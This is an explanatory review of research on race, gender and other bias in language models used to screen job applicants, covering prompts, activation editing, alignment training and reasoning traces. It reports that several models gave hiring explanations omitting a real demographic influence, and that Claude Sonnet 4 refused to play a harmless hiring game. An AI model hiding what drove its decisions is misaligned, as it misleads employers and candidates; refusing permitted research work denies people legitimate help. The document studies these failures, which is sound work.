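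| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction removed more than half of Llama's gap but only a sixth of DeepSeek's. With the instruction, GPT-4o would still choose its own summary about 80% of the time. One possible reason is that the instruction told the models to judge quality, and a model that rates its own style more highly can follow it and still choose its own summary.

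The vote did better with all three models, but part of that improvement would occur even if the two small models voted at random. They would then outvote the large model a quarter of the time, which would halve any gap and reduce GPT-4o's from 82 to 41 points. The actual falls were larger, so the small models probably contributed more than noise. But random votes would also weaken the large model's good judgments, and the published results give the panel's bias without its accuracy. An employer should check that a panel like this still picks the better candidate.

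### Stereotypes that form during the task

A model can also develop a bias it didn't start with. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a game that psychologists had designed for people. They told models that they were hiring consultants in a fictional city whose residents come from four villages. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a vacancy and one applicant from each village. It chose one applicant and learned at once whether the hire had succeeded. Each successful hire earned it a point.

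The jobs fell into four classes, according to how warm and how competent people think the workers are, with doctors in one class and janitors in another. The model wasn't told that every applicant had the same 90% chance of success in every job.

Suppose the model picks a Tufa for the first doctor vacancy. The hire will probably succeed, so the model picks a Tufa again next time and gets no evidence that an Aima would have done just as well. Wekis fail as lawyers one time in ten, and a single failure may lead the model to avoid hiring them as lawyers for the rest of the game. The model has tried too few alternatives to tell luck from ability. The scoring doesn't correct the mistake, because any way of choosing earns 36 points on average.

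To measure the result, the researchers calculated how concentrated each group was in certain classes of job. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of a group's hires in class *i*, the stratification index is

2 − average over the groups of (−Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>)

The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if each group is split evenly between two classes, and 2 if each group works in only one. Random hiring gives about 0.25, because 40 hires are never spread perfectly evenly. People scored 0.84. The leading models in the study averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models scored higher than their predecessors, although they usually do better on standard tests of bias.

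The groups ended up in different jobs each time the game restarted, which suggests that chance mattered more than any association with the invented names. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception, as its assignments were more similar across games when it answered without written reasoning. The prompt always listed the four groups in the same order, so an order effect may have contributed.

### Fairness prompts and a diversity bonus

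Wu and colleagues tested four changes to the prompt.

| Change | What the prompt said |
|---|---|
| Fairness instruction | "Try to be fair in your decisions" |
| Impartial role | The model is an assistant that values equality, fairness and three other virtues |
| Local norm | The city's residents share a norm of valuing diversity |
| Diversity bonus | Extra points for variety, which shrink each time the model hires from the same group for the same kind of job |

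The fairness instruction, the role and the norm sometimes reduced the segregation, but much less than the bonus did. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when given the impartial role. With the bonus, almost every model segregated less than random hiring would, although Gemini's assignments remained segregated.

The bonus for each hire was 1 / (1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of earlier hires from that group in that class of job. The first hire earned 1 extra point, the second 0.5 and the third 0.33. If a class has ten vacancies, filling them all from one group earns about 2.9 bonus points, while spreading them as evenly as possible over the four groups earns about 6.7. Over four such classes, spreading hires evenly earns about 15 more points, with the same expected number of successful hires.

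The bonus worked because it changed the model's goal, but it rewards equal representation rather than indifference to ethnicity. A model can score lower than random hiring would only by keeping track of which groups it has already hired from, so the bonus would contradict an instruction to ignore ethnicity. Wu and colleagues also warn that the bonus could reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really differed in something relevant, such as education.

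Better information about the applicants helped too. In a version of the game about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for adding hair colour and tattoo shape. A real résumé contains far more relevant detail than a village name, so the game probably exaggerates how much a model would stereotype real applicants.

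The mechanism also requires the model to remember earlier hires and how they turned out, so a model that judges each résumé in a fresh request can't learn a stereotype this way. The risk is greater with an AI agent that keeps notes on past hires. An employer could remove group labels from those notes or have the agent try a wider range of candidates before it draws conclusions.

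## Why does bias survive an instruction to be impartial?

An instruction to ignore gender and race leaves the name, college and hobbies in the prompt, and any of them can still affect the model's decision. The instruction may fail for several reasons. The model may represent gender and race internally and use them, or infer them from other details when the name is missing. It may imitate the kind of screener it associates with a particular company. It may also be unable to work out what it would have decided without the information, or to report what influenced it.

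More than one of these explanations could be true. The evidence is strongest for the internal representation, because researchers have altered it and seen the decisions change. The idea about companies is only a conjecture from a forum discussion.

### Editing a model's internal activity

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Related ideas tend to push activations in similar directions, so researchers can look for a direction that separates prompts about men from prompts about women. Karvonen and Marks found such directions for gender and race in four open models, then neutralized both while the models screened résumés. Their method has four steps.

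1. Average the activations for each group. The examples came from the short, invented scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, not from résumés.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that the most variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the whole list to a length of 1. The result is a direction, *u*.
3. Measure how far along *u* each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, *b*.
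4. During screening, move every activation along *u* until it reaches *b*.

If *v* is the original activation, the edited one is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

The product *v* · *u* measures how far *v* lies along the direction. Multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results gives this product. Karvonen and Marks made one such correction for race and one for gender at every token and every layer.

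In an invented example, a model's activations contain only two numbers, which vary equally. The average activation is (11, 9) for White candidates and (5, 1) for Black candidates. The difference is (6, 8). Dividing it by its length, 10, gives the direction *u*, (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 13.8 and 3.8 along this direction, with a midpoint of 8.8. The table shows what happens to two copies of one résumé.

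| Name on the résumé | Activation | Position along *u* | Distance from midpoint | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding | (7, 12) | 13.8 | +5 | (4, 8) |
| Black-sounding | (1, 4) | 3.8 | −5 | (4, 8) |

The two copies become identical, so the name can no longer change the decision. A different résumé with an activation of (11, 9) would move to (8, 5), so the model could still tell it apart from the original. In a real model, the copies would not match exactly because a name also affects activations in other directions.

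Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because a simpler method, setting the position along *u* to zero, damaged the Gemma-3 models so severely that they could not give valid answers.

### Remaining gaps and side effects

The prompts still contained fairness instructions, which alone had left large gaps with the Meta description. After the editing, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The table shows how the editing affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates accepted with the Meta description.

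| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | Accepted, before | Accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The cost to general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B. With the bare prompt, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

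Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes with the Meta description mainly to bias correction. That is plausible for Mistral but not for Gemma-3 12B. Before the editing, Gemma-3 12B favoured Black candidates by about 10 points and women by about 3. Raising every group to the acceptance rate of Black women would have increased the overall rate by about 6.5 points, but it rose by 13.5. The editing must therefore have made this model generally more lenient, and leniency can narrow a gap by itself. Leniency can't explain the whole result, though, because Mistral's gap also closed while that model became stricter.

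### What the editing proves

The editing changed only the activations, not the prompt, and the gaps nearly disappeared. Something the models encoded along those directions must therefore have caused most of the bias, despite the instruction to disregard race and gender. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and decisions would be.

The directions may contain more than race and gender. A direction that separates White from Black people will also pick up anything else the model associates with the two groups, such as wealth or region. The edited model may also retain other traces of race, because the method corrects only a difference between averages along a single line.

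The result also does not explain why a company description matters so much. Presumably the models represent race when they read the bare prompt too, yet that prompt produced almost no gap. Karvonen and Marks looked inside models that seemed fair with the bare prompt for signs that bias would appear later. Models with more internal features related to race or gender tended to develop larger gaps. But the researchers tested few models, warn that they may have found this pattern by chance, and could not reliably predict which fairness instructions would fail.

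Editing a model also has practical limits. Someone has to choose the groups in advance, and Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and White candidates and men and women. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who uses GPT-4o over the internet can't apply it. In *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a LessWrong forum post about the experiments, the researchers say they did not compare editing with further training, which might also work.

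### A race signal that depends on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a similar idea. They tried changing the activations of their two small models after fairness sentences had failed.

Researchers looked for the part of an activation that carries the applicant's race. To test a part, they copied it from one applicant's activation into another's and checked whether this had the same effect on the decision as changing the name. In Gemma 2B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, a part with 500 dimensions worked best. Copying it gave the expected decision in up to 85% of cases for university admissions and 84% for hiring. The prompt never stated anyone's race, so the model must have derived it from the name.

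Replacing this part with its average across applicants cut Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring, while raising acceptance rates by only 5.0 and 2.3 points. Deleting it made Gemma reject every job applicant. Deleting 500 random dimensions had the same effect, which shows how easily deleting dimensions can break a small model. With Llama 3.2 3B, averaging reduced bias by 32% in admissions but did not work for hiring.

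Nguyen and Tan then tested whether the part they had found for Gemma's admissions decisions would work elsewhere.

| New setting | Bias score, before | Bias score, after | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 |
| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 |
| Race stated in the profile | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 |

The method carried over from admissions to hiring. But when the same admissions profile was formatted as a bulleted list, the edited model accepted almost no one, so its lower bias score did not show that its decisions were fairer. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire activation worked about as well as averaging only the race part, so the improvement may have had little to do with race.

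Karvonen and Marks's edits generalized much better than Nguyen and Tan's, carrying over from invented scenarios to real résumés at several companies. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited a single direction for each attribute throughout the model, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions in one layer at the last token. No experiment has shown which of these differences matters. If models encode race differently when the layout changes, that might also help explain why the same fairness instruction works with one prompt and fails with another.

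### Bias inside a model with no gap in hiring

A model can represent groups differently without treating them differently. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied how three small open models represent a person's expertise. They averaged the activations for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years", then subtracted the average for sentences where people described themselves as beginners.

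Adding the resulting direction to a model's activations made the model hire more people, and subtracting the direction made it hire fewer. Gemma-2 2B normally hired 50% of candidates for a technology job, but 75% with the direction added and 25% with it subtracted. Fuentes and Mueller report that the strength of this direction's signal varied with candidates' demographics, although hiring rates showed no significant difference between groups.

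These models would look fair in a paired test, but a change in the prompt might make the hidden difference visible. That would fit the jump from the bare prompt to the Meta description, though Fuentes and Mueller didn't test it. Their evidence also has weaknesses. In a related experiment on answers to professional questions, they describe hidden differences by race in the text but report in a chart's caption that differences by gender and race were not significant. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so that model was probably relying on something other than expertise.

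### What alignment training adds

Asking a model to be fair may not remove a preference that comes from the same training that taught it about fairness. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, provide the comparison that the overcorrection hypothesis lacked. They tested 29 models, ten of them both before and after alignment training, on 177 American occupations. The profiles stated each candidate's gender, race and disability outright.

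After alignment training, models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. In the ten matched pairs, training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disability.

Alignment training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates by 396% and 413%, only somewhat more than the 235–352% increase in the weight the models gave to qualifications. Before this training, the models barely responded to either demographics or qualifications, so much of the growth in demographic effects may come from the models learning to do the task at all.

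Wang and colleagues found matching changes inside Olmo-3 32B, an open model. In its final layer, training had shifted the effect of being female or Black towards hiring, and the effect of being disabled slightly against it. The model's safety training data may explain the contrast. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. This explanation is plausible but rests on three groups and one family of models. The study also compared stages of training rather than prompts, so it doesn't show how the aligned models would respond to a fairness instruction.

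### Why a model can't pretend not to know

To ignore a candidate's gender, a model has to produce the answer it would have given without that information. People are bad at this. For example, after learning how something turned out, they misjudge what they would have predicted. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested whether models have the same difficulty.

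Researchers can easily get a model's blinded answer by deleting the information about gender and race and asking again. Christian and Mazor took 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to promote someone or approve a loan, and wrote a version of each for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, plus one that mentioned neither. They measured, in log odds, how far the model's answer moved from its blinded answer. A shift of 1.34 could raise a 50% chance of a yes to 79%.

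| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Estimate your answer if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted copy, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and the most literal, which asked for an estimate of the answer without the information, moved them furthest. The instructions also partly reduced the differences between groups, while the redacted copy left no statistically detectable difference. Both can happen because an instruction can shift the answers for every group together. Qwen, for example, became more likely to say yes.

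Some of the difference may come from the extra text, since the blinded versions apparently contained no instruction. A large change in log odds also doesn't necessarily change a decision, because a model that is nearly certain of a yes can become more certain. The experiment still shows that a model told to ignore information doesn't respond as if it had never seen it. In the Japanese résumé test by Hoffstedde and colleagues, removing the name also worked after an instruction to disregard it had failed.

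Christian and Mazor also let the models send a redacted request to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen sent one in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. But a third of GPT-4.1's requests and 78% of Qwen's still contained a gendered pronoun, so the copy wasn't always blind to gender.

### Clues that remain without a name

Removing a candidate's name doesn't always hide their race. In one test, Karvonen and Marks removed names and email addresses, then added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal that a candidate was Black, and Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, to signal that a candidate was White. When the prompt included the Meta description and a fairness instruction, the models favoured candidates from the historically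 Black colleges.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also suggest prestige or a region, and Morehouse signals gender because it is a men's college. Their best evidence that race was involved is that editing the race direction greatly reduced the gap, even though they had calculated that direction from scenarios unrelated to these colleges.

The largest test of subtler clues is from Singapore. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote one anonymous résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One version might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Tamil and classical Indian dance. They submitted all 4,100 résumés, including the originals, to 18 models.

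Models could identify candidates' ethnicity with an F1 score of at least 0.92 and their gender with a score of at least 0.91. F1 measures accuracy, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows how Gemini 3 Flash's scores rose as the researchers added more details.

| Details on the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | About 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | About 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
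| Languages, activities and volunteering | About 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Only the languages listed on a résumé revealed ethnicity, so an employer could hide it by deleting the language section. No single deletion would reliably hide gender, because several weak clues together revealed it.

The details also affected the results. Chinese men ranked highest on average, whether models compared each version with the plain résumé or scored candidates separately. Indian candidates ranked lowest in the comparisons and Malay women in the scores. Men also outscored women in all four ethnic groups, the reverse of what most tests with names have found. A model that prefers women's names may therefore not favour hobbies associated with women.

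However, a model that can infer a candidate's group may not use that inference. It might choose the candidate from the robotics club because the club suggests technical skill. Tan and colleagues excluded advertisements that required a particular language. When language was the only difference, all four models they checked chose the version associated with Chinese candidates most often. That makes relevance to the job a less likely explanation, but the models may still have treated Mandarin as useful in Singapore.

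Asking for two or three sentences of reasons before the verdict slightly widened the average gap between the best and worst groups, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scores. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall pattern was not statistically significant, so asking for reasons doesn't appear to be a dependable remedy. The study didn't compare prompts with and without a fairness instruction. But an instruction that names only gender and race doesn't specify whether the model should also ignore a detail such as a dance class.

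### Does the model imitate a company's screener?

One reader of the LessWrong post suggested a different explanation for the effect of company descriptions. On this account, a model given Meta's name predicts how a screener at Meta would behave, and the predicted screener favours certain groups. A bare prompt gives the model no company to imitate, so it behaves like the neutral assistant it was trained to be.

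This is a conjecture that no one in the discussion had tested. It has some indirect support, since a model told to be Mary Wollstonecraft chose the woman 99% of the time, which looks like imitation. It would also explain why the gap remained when the researchers deleted the diversity passages from Meta's description, because Meta's name was still there.

One of the researchers called the idea plausible but objected that telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates sometimes raised the gap from about 2 points to 10, though that instruction has nothing to do with a company's politics. Readers proposed testing firms with other reputations, such as Chinese, Russian or Indian technology companies. If the gap shrank or reversed, the idea would be much more credible.

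Another reader suggested that a model might treat a fairness instruction as a hint about whom to favour, because people usually write such instructions to help underrepresented groups. This too is untested, but it would fit the finding that the diversity line made gender differences in hiring easier to detect.

### Reasons that never mention race or gender

An employer may not be able to catch bias by reading a model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks checked more than 1,000 of them, from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude, in settings where the outcomes were clearly biased. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the text, and found no mention of race or gender.

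Claude Sonnet 4, the model studied most closely, can reason at length before it answers. It selected Black candidates and women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White candidates and men. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed its decision, and its reasoning in those cases contained no acknowledgment of demographic influence.

In one example, Claude gave a military technology specialist an interview under the name Tamika Williams (she/her) and a rejection under the name Todd Baker (he/him). In both explanations, Claude praised the candidate's long experience and engineering degree, and noted the government background and the poorly presented résumé. It concluded that Williams's skills would transfer to a private company, but treated the same background as a reason to doubt that Baker belonged in the top tier. Either explanation would look reasonable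 to someone who hadn't seen the other.

Some of the 63 decisions might have changed anyway. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a test of newer models, found that changing demographic details altered GPT-6 Luna's shortlists about as much as rerunning the same request did, and altered GPT-6.1 Sol's even less. Neither model showed a significant demographic effect on scores or ranks. If a decision changed only because of random variation, an explanation that leaves out race is accurate. But random variation alone wouldn't produce a 10-point gap in one direction, so at least some of Claude's explanations must have omitted a real influence.

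The models may not mention demographics in their reasoning because the task is easy enough to do without writing anything out. A model has to write out the steps of a long calculation, but it can decide yes or no on a résumé without them and produce a justification to match. The researchers say in the LessWrong post that it is unclear whether the model "knows" it is biased. Training may also discourage models from naming race as a reason. When the models wrote out their reasoning, Karvonen and Marks found clearer signs of demographic features by tracing back from later layers than from the final answer. This hints that the model suppresses the information in what it writes, but they describe the analysis as exploratory.

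Biased reasoning and biased answers go together to some extent. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found correlations between the two that were mostly below 0.6. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore reveal some bias, but reasoning that looks unbiased is weak evidence of a fair decision.

### A wider search for unmentioned biases

Karvonen and Marks checked only the biases they had thought of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. A language model read 30 inputs for each task and proposed details that might affect decisions. The pipeline then added or removed each detail and applied McNemar's test to the decisions that changed. The researchers counted a bias as unmentioned if the tested model cited the detail in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

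They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The table shows the largest unmentioned gap in hiring, in percentage points.

| Model | Favouring women | Favouring Black-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

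A model with a dash may still be biased. Its responses may have mentioned the detail too often for the effect to count, the effect may not have been significant, or the search may never have tested the idea on that model. Gemma 3 12B's decisions, for example, changed with gender, but its responses mentioned gender.

The search also found an effect that few people would think to check for, which is that QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking candidates by 4 points for a software engineering job whose description didn't ask for languages. Two models gave more loans to applicants who wrote formally. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, so some of these may be legitimate reasons that the models didn't state.

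To check the method, the researchers gave a model secret biases through its system prompt. The search found 85% of them and correctly excluded every bias the model had been told to state openly. It can still miss any detail the first model doesn't propose.

At least one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, can include demographic information in its reasoning. It brought up one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and described one applicant as a "likely underrepresented minority based on name". In admissions, it sometimes counted this in the applicant's favour. In loan decisions, it noted such details but called them irrelevant. Including this information doesn't make a model's decisions fair, and a model can call a detail irrelevant and still be influenced by it.

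### System prompt or user's message

The position of the information in the prompt may affect how strongly it influences a model. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 groups. They put this either in the system prompt ("You are talking to ...") or in the user's message ("I am ..."). The models then described other groups and ranked the priority of cases such as four patients waiting for an organ transplant.

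In five of the six models, the descriptions varied more with the user's identity when it was given in the system prompt than when it came from the user. The exception was GPT-4o mini, where placement made almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed most. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, it described centrists as people who help preserve economic inequality. When the same information came from the user, it described them neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from both sides.

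In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rankings also moved further from the no-identity rankings when the user's identity was in the system prompt. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro changed the order of the transplant patients and its way of speaking when the system prompt said that the user was Black.

But the prompts differed in wording as well as placement. Only the system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That sentence is practically a request for a tailored answer, so it could account for much of the effect.

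The identity also belonged to the person asking, not to someone the model was judging, so Neumann and colleagues' results don't show that a candidate's gender would matter more in a system prompt than in a résumé. But they give employers a reason to keep candidates' details out of the system prompt until someone runs a paired test with the same words in both places.
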